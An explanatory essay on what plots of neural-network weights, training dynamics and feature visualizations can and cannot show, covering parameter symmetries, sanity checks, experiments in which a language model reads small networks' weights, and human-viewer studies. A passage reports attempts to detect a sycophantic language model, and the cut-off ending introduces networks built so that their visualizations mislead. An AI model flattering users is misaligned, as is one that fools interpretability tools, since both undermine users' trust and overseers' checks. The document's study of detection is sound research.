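# What visualizing training dynamics and raw parameters can and cannot reveal to humans

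## What there is to look at inside a network, and how to test a picture of it

Neural networks are the mathematical functions behind today's image classifiers, chatbots and game-playing programs. Each one turns a list of input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of output numbers through many multiplications and additions. People choose the layout of the calculation, but an automatic procedure called training chooses the numbers to multiply by, so a network can work well without its builders knowing how. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One of their basic methods is to plot the numbers inside a network, or how those numbers change during training, and look for patterns. Some of these patterns have held up under experiment, but others came from the way researchers drew the plot and would have appeared just as clearly for a network that had learned nothing.

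### A network with six weights

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units between input and output, and one output is small enough to work through by hand. In one such network, the first hidden unit multiplies x₁ by 1 and x₂ by −1 and adds the results. The second multiplies x₁ by 0.5 and x₂ by 1 and adds those. Each hidden unit then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is 2 times the first unit's value plus 1 times the second's.

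The six multipliers (1, −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 1) are the weights, or parameters, and they stay the same for every input. An activation is the value a unit takes on one particular input. For the input (2, 1), the activations are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, and the output is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. For the input (1, 2), the first unit's sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, the second unit's activation is 2.5, and the output is 2.5. "Neuron" means a single hidden unit with its incoming weights, its activation and its outgoing weights. Real networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum, which this example omits.

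Suppose the right answer for (2, 1) is 3. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and training tries to lower it. A common choice is the squared error, here (4 − 3)² = 1. The gradient is the list of six rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The second neuron's activation is 2, so the output rises 2 times as fast as that neuron's outgoing weight. The squared error rises at twice the current error, or 2 times as fast as the output, so the rate for this weight is 2·2 = 4. A gradient step multiplies each rate by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.01, this weight goes from 1 to 1 − 0.01·4 = 0.96. The same arithmetic for the other five gives incoming weights of (0.92, −1.04) and (0.46, 0.98) and a first outgoing weight of 1.98. The output for (2, 1) is now about 3.41 and the loss about 0.17.

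Training a real network repeats this step thousands or millions of times, usually on batches of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. In the example above, the six original numbers would be one checkpoint and the six new ones another.

### What people draw, and what gets in the way

Researchers mostly visualize weights, activations, the loss landscape, or change over training. The weights of the small network fit in a heatmap of six coloured squares. Its activations can be plotted as points on a plane, at (1, 2) for the first input and (0, 2.5) for the second. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights at once, so even this network's landscape is defined over six dimensions. People therefore plot a slice of it, showing the loss along one or two chosen directions. Change over training can be shown as a curve of the loss, a path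 from checkpoint to checkpoint, or an animation of any of the other plots.

Six dimensions are already too many to show on a page, and real networks have far more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one pixel per weight, a heatmap of it would fill about 340,000 4K screens. Anyone who draws a network this large therefore has to select, average or flatten, and each of those choices can hide a pattern or create one.

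Intuition from flat drawings also carries over badly to spaces with many dimensions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the bell curve as an example. In one or two dimensions, most random draws from it land near the middle, but in many dimensions, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at about the same distance from the centre.

### Different weights, same function

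Another problem, which more screens would not solve, is that many different-looking sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Two changes to the small network show this.

First, its two neurons have no natural order. Swapping them along with their outgoing weights only reorders the two terms in the output sum. Swapping the incoming weights alone would change the output, giving 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 for the input (2, 1). Second, multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. If the first layer is multiplied by 10, every activation grows tenfold, and dividing the second layer by 10 restores the original output. The factor can differ from neuron to neuron.

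| Version | First neuron: incoming; outgoing | Second neuron: incoming; outgoing | Activations for (2, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1); 2 | (0.5, 1); 1 | 1, 2 | 4 |
| Neurons swapped | (0.5, 1); 1 | (1, −1); 2 | 2, 1 | 4 |
| First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | (10, −10); 0.2 | (5, 10); 0.1 | 10, 20 | 4 |
| Only the first neuron rescaled | (10, −10); 0.2 | (0.5, 1); 1 | 10, 2 | 4 |

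The outputs also match for every other input. On a heatmap, the third version has a very bright first layer and a nearly blank second one, and in the last version the first neuron looks much larger than its neighbour, but neither contrast affects what the network computes.

These are the permutation and rescaling symmetries. In networks with biases, swapping two neurons also swaps their biases, and rescaling a neuron multiplies its bias by the same factor as its incoming weights (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). A layer of *d* neurons has *d*! possible orderings and *d* free scaling factors (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Multiplying the number of orderings in each layer gives the total for the network. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, *Git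 Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts that total at 10 to the power 55,109. An upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10 to the power 82.

Reordering works with any activation rule that all the neurons in a layer share. Rescaling needs a rule like ReLU and fails for the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh, although *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that flipping the signs of all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights has no effect on the output. Transformers, the design behind current language models, allow even more changes. Their attention layers compare pieces of text using two weight matrices, the query and the key, and only the product of these matrices affects the comparison. Zhao and colleagues show that one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix, undo the change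 in the key matrix, and get the same outputs. A heatmap of either matrix alone could therefore look very different without any change in what the network does.

This matters for reading pictures of weights because, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states in general form, a quantity that changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of that particular set of weights and gives no information about the function itself. Such a quantity may still matter for training. One gradient step cut the small network's loss from 1 to 0.17. With the same step size, a step on the version with both layers rescaled would raise the loss from 1 to about 81, because that version has small outgoing weights and large activations multiplying them. Pictures of the loss around a set of weights, and measures of sharpness (how steeply the loss rises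 near a minimum), can depend on the scaling for the same reason.

### When a picture counts as evidence

A picture can give a researcher an idea to test by other means. Almost any picture will do for this, even a misleading one, because the test will show whether the idea is right. A picture offered as evidence of how a network works has to meet a much higher standard. Leavitt and Morcos complained in 2020 that interpretability researchers kept going from using pictures as a source of ideas to using them as evidence, encouraged by graphics that produce a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not they are faithful. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues still found that researchers commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

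How well a claim about a network can be tested depends on how it is worded. Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim that neurons responding to one particular feature are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague for any result to count against it. The claim that such neurons exist could turn out false, but little follows if it is true. A better claim is that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest claim in their series is that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It comes with an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. If so, removing a combination that represents curves should lower accuracy more. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that testable claims are now more common in work that intervenes on networks, though these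 claims are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. By its standard, a claim solid enough to use for debugging a network needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success.

Five tests help determine whether a picture is evidence: comparing it with a control picture, using it to predict something new, running an ablation, repeating it across training runs, and trying it with human viewers.

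A control picture is the same plot made from random data or from an untrained network. If it looks like the original, the original is not evidence of what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are heatmaps over an input image that mark the pixels most relevant to the network's output. They drew the maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, starting from the output end and redrawing the maps each time. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave essentially the same map throughout, while the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. With another method, integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks had been randomized, even though the rank correlation between old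 and new maps, with signs included, had fallen to zero almost at once. They also trained networks on shuffled labels as a second control and ran an edge detector as a third. The edge detector uses no network, yet it produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

The problem also affects methods other than saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain activity from the standard analysis. The machine-learning counterpart used BERT, a language model, with random weights and 300 film reviews. Across a grid of layers and activation directions, many activations had nominally significant correlations with whether a review was favourable. The usual correction for multiple comparisons removes these correlations,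 but it does not remove effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. Ruling those out requires a network as the control. Researchers can fully randomize the network, reset a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained checkpoint, and each of these controls rules out a different explanation.

Passing the control test shows only that a picture depends on the network. The second test is whether someone who has seen the picture can predict something that was not used to draw it. In the small network, the incoming weights (1, −1) suggest that the first neuron will be silent whenever x₂ exceeds x₁, and it is silent on the input (1, 2). In a large network the prediction is much less certain, because most neurons take their input from other neurons. Sharkey and colleagues list several forms of this test: predicting activations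 on new inputs, finding inputs on which the network will fail, or using the explanation to build a replacement part by hand and checking that the network still works.

Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network to see what changes. Zeroing the first neuron's activation for the input (2, 1) lowers the output from 4 to 2. Doing the same for (1, 2) changes nothing because the neuron was already inactive, so the result depends on the choice of inputs. In larger networks, redundancy also makes a null result hard to interpret. A language model trained in 2017 contained a neuron that became famous for how well it tracked the sentiment of a text. Leavitt and Morcos report that later researchers removed it and the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. Either the neuron contributed little, or other parts could do the same work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats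 such redundancy as a basic problem for ablation, because several pathways may each suffice for the same behaviour. Ablation also cannot show whether the network needed to develop the neuron in the first place, because it only tests a network whose other weights took shape with the neuron present.

A pattern that appears in one training run may be specific to that run. Permutation symmetry makes it harder to check whether the pattern recurs in others. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and so also determines the order in which the neurons end up. Neuron 17 in one network therefore has no special relation to neuron 17 in another, and unless the neurons are matched first, heatmaps of the two networks can differ everywhere even if both learned the same thing. Ainsworth and colleagues matched neurons across runs by similar activations or by similar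 weights, and matching by weights took seconds to a few minutes. After matching, they could blend the weights of two separately trained image classifiers in any proportion without the loss rising above that of the originals. Matching does not always work, and they constructed one case in which no reordering aligns two solutions.

The last test, for any picture meant to help people understand a model, is whether they do better with it than without it. Leavitt and Morcos found that many studies never run this test, and the results they collected for saliency maps were discouraging. In a 2017 experiment with a network that answers questions about photographs, people who saw the maps were no better at predicting its behaviour. A 2020 study found only a weak improvement when people predicted a classifier's output on new images.

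## Heatmaps of raw weights: guessing which game a network plays

The first layer of a network is the easiest to read as a picture, because each of its weights multiplies one input. When the inputs are pixels, a viewer can arrange a neuron's weights in the positions of the pixels they multiply and see them as a small image, called a filter. AlexNet, an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each is 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and the network slides it across the photograph. Many look like stripes at some angle and others like blobs of colour, so people describe the layer as a set of edge and colour detectors.

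Arithmetic supports that description. If a filter has positive weights on its left half and negative weights of equal size on its right half, its output is zero on an evenly lit patch, because the two halves cancel, and large where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right.

Weights between hidden layers don't correspond to pixels. *Reading Made-Up Minds* recounts an old objection to neural networks, that their knowledge consists of numbers with no visible meaning. In November 2026, however, a group at MIT reported that a language model could interpret small networks directly from those numbers.

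### The game-naming experiment

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, trained four small networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Each learned a simplified version of one video game on a 10×10 grid: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway. They pasted each network's weights as text into a prompt for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, and asked which game the network had learned. Astra had to answer in a single response, without code or a calculator. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, compared the four prompts and found that only the weights differed.

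Astra identified all four games. It recognized Breakout from 17,253 weights, with a stated confidence of 99%. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks.

Weaker models can do this too. Willison gave the prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It named Pac-Man after 46 minutes (with a stated confidence of 72%), Breakout after 52 (88%) and Pong after 65 (75%), and was still working on Freeway when Willison published. Its answers also described the layout, placing the player's paddle in Pong on the right-hand side, moving up and down, and the paddle in Breakout on the bottom row, with the bricks at the top.

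The form of the input explains how the weights could contain so much about the layout. These networks receive five 10×10 grids, called channels, rather than a screen image. Each channel marks where one kind of thing is on the board, and the prompt labels the channels by role, for example "agent" for the player and "moving objects" for balls or ghosts. A weight in the first layer therefore applies to one kind of thing at one position, such as the player in row 10, column 4.

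### The same weights as a heatmap

Goedecke (2026) replied the next day, in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, that a person could also name the games with three lines of Python and a heatmap.

The input has five channels of 100 cells, or 500 values. The first hidden layer has 32 neurons, so it has 500 × 32 = 16,000 weights, which is 93% of the network's parameters. (The other 1,253 are exactly enough for this layer's 32 biases, a second hidden layer of 32 neurons, and five outputs.) The code groups the 16,000 weights by channel, row and column, so that each cell of each channel has a list of 32 weights, one for each neuron it feeds. It then reduces each list to its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The resulting 500 numbers fill five heatmaps of 100 squares each.

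In the six-weight network from the previous section, the input x₁ connects to the two neurons through weights 1 and 0.5, so the norm of its weights is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12. The input x₂ connects through weights −1 and 1, which have norm √2 ≈ 1.41. On a heatmap, x₂ would be somewhat brighter.

Reordering the neurons doesn't change these norms, because a sum of squares is the same in any order, but rescaling the neurons does. In the earlier version with only the first neuron rescaled, the norms are 10.01 and 10.05, so the inputs look almost the same. Squaring also discards the signs, so a cell that excites a neuron looks the same as one that silences it. The heatmap therefore shows which cells the network is sensitive to, but not which moves it makes in response.

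The baseline is the heatmap of an untrained network, which we can estimate. If the starting weights are independent random numbers with the same spread, the norm of 32 of them varies by only about an eighth from cell to cell, so the heatmap is nearly uniform, with light speckle. But in Goedecke's heatmaps, the agent channel for Breakout has a horizontal line along the bottom, and the moving-objects channel for Pac-Man has the shape of the maze. Random starting weights would almost never produce either pattern.

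Goedecke thinks anyone shown the heatmaps without the games' names would immediately recognize at least three of the four. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News disagreed that the games are obvious. Goedecke attributed this to unfamiliarity with what toy game maps look like and which games researchers tend to pick. That reply partly concedes the commenter's point, because a line along the bottom row would fit Space Invaders as well as Breakout, and a viewer needs a short list of likely games in mind to interpret it. Researchers could easily settle the dispute by showing unlabelled heatmaps to people who have not read the posts and counting the right answers.

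Astra may be doing something close to looking at a picture. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) followed up on a diagram of the Pac-Man maze that Astra had drawn using only the weights. Eam and Skye gave Astra the colour values of a playing card image as a plain list of numbers, without the header that gives the width and height. Astra guessed that it was probably the jack of spades. It made the same guess when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94, so it was not simply relying on a round number to line up the rows. If Astra can do this with an image's colour values, it should easily be able to do it with a first layer laid out on a game board, and the game-naming result is then mainly evidence about Astra's ability to turn lists of numbers into pictures.

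### Where raw weights were not enough

The MIT post contained seven other experiments, and its summary made them easy to conflate. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) called it misleading for that reason and sorted the experiments by what Astra was allowed to use. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorted them by strength of evidence. The table combines both accounts of the experiments that involved an existing network.

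| Task | Size of network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 weights | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a driving network that always fails | 172,000 | Raw weights and one recorded failure | From 0 of 256 runs to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 attempts, with three languages to choose from |
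| Spot a sycophantic language model | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 |
| Spot a sycophantic language model | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 runs of the model | From 7.9% to 48.1% |

Maier put the game-naming and shape-naming results among the weaker evidence. There were four correct answers for games and three for shapes, on networks whose layout reveals a lot about the answer. In the shape experiment, the readable layer is the last one. Its weights connect hidden units to output pixels, so they are already close to pictures of the shape. Even so, Astra drew outlines where the networks produce filled shapes.

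The failures came with a sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its users or flatter them. Working from the weights alone, Astra failed in all four attempts, even with Python. The researchers then let it see attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of a text, for up to 16 texts of its choice. With these, it picked out the sycophantic model in all three pairs it was shown, though Maier points out that guessing would do as well one time in eight. The method that works for the games relies on weights tied to positions on a grid, such as a weight in the Breakout network that stands for a paddle in a given cell. Sycophancy has no such position, and no single weight in a language model stands for it, so that method can't be used to find it.

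The driving experiment is better evidence that Astra could read weights, because the reading led to a change that worked. The network controls a car that has to back up before jumping a ramp, and the car had never succeeded. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one edit, without tools, and the car then succeeded in every test run. In the previous section's terms, this is a successful prediction about something new. Maier considers the measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

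Astra achieved the improvement in mathematics, which drew the most attention, by running the model rather than looking at its raw weights. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often fell into repetitive loops and reached the length limit before it could answer. According to Goedecke, Astra wrote four pairs of texts, measured which weights contributed to looping, and reduced those weights until the looping eased, much as a competent human researcher would have done. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Maier's figures fit the explanation that the edit helped by reducing loops. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, while Gemma 3, a model that rarely loops, went from 6.8% to at most 7.7% under the same treatment.

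### Why the first layer looks like its data

The line under the Breakout board has a simple mathematical cause, which also shows how much it can tell anyone about learning. Write *xᵢ* for the value of input *i*, *wᵢⱼ* for the weight from that input to neuron *j*, *zⱼ* for that neuron's sum, and *L* for the loss. Increasing *wᵢⱼ* by a small amount raises *zⱼ* by *xᵢ* times that amount. If *δⱼ* is the rate at which the loss changes as *zⱼ* increases, the gradient for the weight is

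∂*L*/∂*wᵢⱼ* = *xᵢ* · *δⱼ*.

The gradient for each weight is its input times an error term, which is the same for all the weights leading into one neuron. In the six-weight network, the first neuron's error term was 4, so the inputs 2 and 1 gave gradients of 8 and 4. If x₂ had been 0, its weight to that neuron would not have changed, whatever the error.

Adding up all the steps of plain gradient descent with step size *η* gives

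final *wᵢⱼ* = initial *wᵢⱼ* − *η* · (sum over all steps of *xᵢ* · *δⱼ*).

Each neuron's incoming weights are therefore its starting weights plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. That sum is a mixture of images in an image network and of board positions in the game networks.

In Breakout the paddle stays on the bottom row. Every other cell of the agent channel is always zero, so the weights for those cells never receive a gradient and keep their random starting values. Within this channel, training can change only the bottom row's weights, which is why that row can stand out as a line in the heatmap. A viewer can recognize the game from this line because it shows where the paddle can be, but the line would appear even if the network had learned to play badly, since a losing player's paddle is on the same row. To find out how much of the heatmap reflects skill, one could train a network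 on the same positions with the rewards shuffled, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image labels, and compare the two heatmaps.

### Patterns that training did not make

If an input is always zero, the weights attached to it keep their initial values throughout training. Will Depue, an AI researcher, demonstrated this in July 2026 by drawing a smiley face into a network's initial weights and then training the network to classify handwritten digits. The face was still visible afterwards.

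MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits, consists of 28×28-pixel images with the digit in the middle, and the corners are blank in every image. If blank pixels have the value zero, any part of a drawing that lies on these corner pixels receives no gradient. Many programs shift the pixel values before training, which gives blank pixels a fixed nonzero value. The weights on the corner pixels then change, but those of one neuron all change by the same amount, so the differences between them, which make up the drawing, remain.

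Near the middle of the image, the pixels are often lit, so the weights do change. A drawing survives there only if its lines are strong compared with the total change. This is quite possible, because the error terms shrink once the network classifies most of its training images correctly, and the weights then nearly stop changing.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can erase the drawing. Whether a viewer still sees a face in the trained network can depend on a single setting that controls how the decay is applied. If it is applied directly to the weights, with a step size of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step multiplies a blank pixel's weight by 0.99999. About 90% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps, and almost nothing after a million. All the blank-pixel weights shrink by the same factor, so the drawing fades without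 changing shape. The drawing disappears much faster if the decay enters through the gradient in Adam, a popular training method that rescales each weight's gradient to roughly the same size. A blank pixel's weight then shrinks by about the full step size each time, so a weight of 0.05 is gone after about fifty steps.

The part of the face that lies on zero-valued pixels also does nothing, since its weights are always multiplied by zero. Deleting it would not change the output for any digit. This part is clearly visible in the trained weights, even though training did not create it and the network does not use it.

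A pattern can also be useful without being learned. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2, a language model from Anthropic, write code to set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier, under a rule against fitting them to data. The first version had line detectors at four angles in its first layer, written from formulas, and classified 71% of the training images correctly. After 50 rounds of feedback and rewriting, the best of three attempts scored 91.3% on new images. A filter's appearance is good evidence of what it responds to, but someone who saw only the line detectors might well mistake them for learned filters like AlexNet's.

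Starting weights also leave traces in larger networks, but nobody can see them in a heatmap. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a statistical fingerprint that a language model has from its random starting weights. After training on about 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), every model tested still matched its own starting version, with p-values below 0.01. These p-values show that the trace is detectable, but not how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that differed only in their starting weights, testing how well a classifier could tell their outputs apart as training went from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The influence of the starting weights was prominent early on and gradually decreased. The two results are compatible, because 10 billion tokens was the earliest point in the longer study.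 For image classifiers, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) varied settings including the training method, step size and regularization (weight decay is one form), and found that the effect of the starting weights on performance depends on the whole training procedure.

A researcher who has the checkpoint from before training can subtract the starting weights from the final ones and plot the difference, which shows only what training changed. Depue's face would vanish from that plot wherever the pixels are blank. The line under the Breakout board would stay because training put it there, but it would still not be evidence that the network plays well.

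When the starting checkpoint is missing, untrained networks of the same design can serve as the control. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained 1,569 small networks to make this comparison possible. In all 240 that learned a task with *C* classes, the first layer had exactly *C* − 1 significant dimensions, meaning directions in which the weights hold more than noise. The centres of *C* classes span the same number of dimensions (three centres span a plane, for example), so this result is expected if the learned part of the first layer is a weighted sum of training inputs. There is no reason to expect random starting weights to produce that number, and it changes with the task, so the pattern comes from learning, even though no one could see it in a heatmap.

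## Images of what a neuron responds to, tested on human viewers

The weights of a neuron beyond the first layer cannot be drawn as an image, so researchers look for inputs that maximize its activation. They can search a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most, or synthesize an image by optimization, a method called feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described the version that most later studies test. In image classifiers, researchers usually apply it to a channel, meaning the outputs of one filter at every position in the image. "Unit" below means either a channel or a single neuron.

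### Climbing the gradient of an activation

Training computes how the loss changes with each weight for fixed inputs, whereas feature visualization holds the weights fixed and computes how one unit's activation changes with each pixel. Adding a small multiple of this gradient to the image raises the activation.

In the six-weight network from the first section, the first neuron's activation is x₁ − x₂ when that is positive, and its gradient there is (1, −1). Suppose the two inputs are pixels that range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the search starts at (0.5, 0.4), where the activation is 0.1. A step of size 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.3) and an activation of 0.3. After a few more steps the image is (1, 0), a white pixel next to a black one, and the activation is 1, the highest this neuron can reach. If the search had started with x₂ larger than x₁, the ReLU's output and gradient would both have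 been zero, and the image would never have changed.

For this neuron, the resulting image only reproduces the weights. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it at every step. Olah and colleagues started from random noise and took 2,560 steps.

Plain gradient ascent fails on a real network because it produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit still responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why these patterns form, but they link them to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Part of the cause seems to be that layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

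### What the constraints contribute

To get a recognizable picture, researchers restrict the search. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which removes noise but also discourages sharp edges that the unit may respond to. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these small changes can build up. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

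A learned prior, which is a second model trained on real photographs, constrains the search more strongly by keeping it among realistic images. It gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the network under study and which from the prior.

Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search, so that their program adjusts the strengths of waves of different widths instead of individual pixels. It scales the waves to carry equal energy and adjusts the colours to match correlations in the training photographs. This changes the path of the search but not the locations of the peaks in the neuron's response. The pictures looked much better, but Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also led it to different peaks.

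The smoothness of a published feature visualization therefore comes largely from the constraints. The motif, such as fur or a curve, is more likely to come from the unit, at least when the constraints are weak. A control picture from an untrained network would show how much of the look appears without learning.

Researchers synthesize images because photographs mix the features that activate a unit with features that merely accompany them. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, a synthesized image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with an added term that pushed the images to differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur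 texture instead. A photograph of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture also strongly activated the unit, which supported this reading. The added term can also mislead, because it sometimes makes unrelated details, such as eyes, appear. For another unit, it produced cats, foxes and cars, a mixture discussed in the next section.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied the prediction test from the first section to feature visualizations, with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. The experiments used GoogLeNet, the classifier Olah and colleagues had used to make their pictures. In the main condition, participants saw nine reference images with very high activations for a unit and nine with very low ones. These were either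 feature visualizations or photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more.

The researchers included the photographs as a simple baseline, but people did better with them than with feature visualizations and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Expertise made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the units were chosen at random or because their visualizations looked clear, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain why feature visualizations did worse.

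Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. Their experiments leave open whether feature visualizations would be better than photographs for predicting responses to unusual inputs.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim about causes directly. The researchers started with photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. The study had 323 crowdworkers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image, and two of the researchers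 also took the test as experts.

| Task and reference images | With feature visualizations | With photographs | With no references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs; 9 high and 9 low references, 10 people | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same, in the second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Choose between two photographs; 1 high reference | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies; 9 high references | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

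Guessing gives 50% in every row. In the covering task, people reached 60% with no references at all, and choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered gives about 63%. Feature visualizations therefore raised accuracy only a few points above these baselines, and had no clear advantage over photographs. The two experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The task may have limited everyone's scores, since a square of fixed size can't always cover just the part of the image that matters.

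### Larger networks and a flaw in the test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that neither larger networks nor more training images made units easier for people to read. The study repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants and 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all of the networks, and none was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which is small and old.

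Feature visualizations did worse than photographs for every network. Part of this gap could come from the settings, which researchers had mostly tuned to make GoogLeNet's pictures look good. The 2023 study adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network, but could not revisit every setting. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues later used this data in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) to check a program that stands in for human viewers. They built it around photographs because people had consistently done worse with feature visualizations.

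*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reported a control experiment that exposed a problem with the test. It replaced the high-activation references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The low-activation references were still on the screen, so participants could reject the photograph that resembled them without knowing what the unit responded to. The 2023 scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32's score was further above its new baseline (about 26 points) than ResNet-50's (about 23).

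This weakens comparisons between networks more than it weakens the comparison between photographs and feature visualizations. In the third row of the table, participants saw one high-activation image and no low-activation ones, so they could not work by elimination in this way. Photographs were still 9 points ahead.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants either clicked where a feature would be active on a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 people and six networks, including four foundation models, which are trained for general use rather than one task. Participants scored 71 to 80 at locating the foundation models' features, where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for a network of the same size trained only to classify labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2, whose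 features they located worst. The study can't show how much feature visualizations helped, because every participant saw one together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active.

To improve the synthesized images, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in several layers have nearly the same distribution as those caused by real reference photographs, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. This removes patterns repeated across the whole image, which would produce too many high activations. For units inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so that grass, for example, should not appear in the picture for a beak detector just because birds often stand on grass. Participants in a user study found the results more understandable than those of earlier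 methods. However, since real photographs guide the image, its realism is weak evidence about what the unit computes. Clearer pictures should also be given the prediction test, because the DINOv2 results show that viewers can be confident and wrong.

### Networks altered to produce any picture

People can do poorly even with an accurate picture of what a neuron responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether such pictures are accurate, and started by building networks for which they are not.

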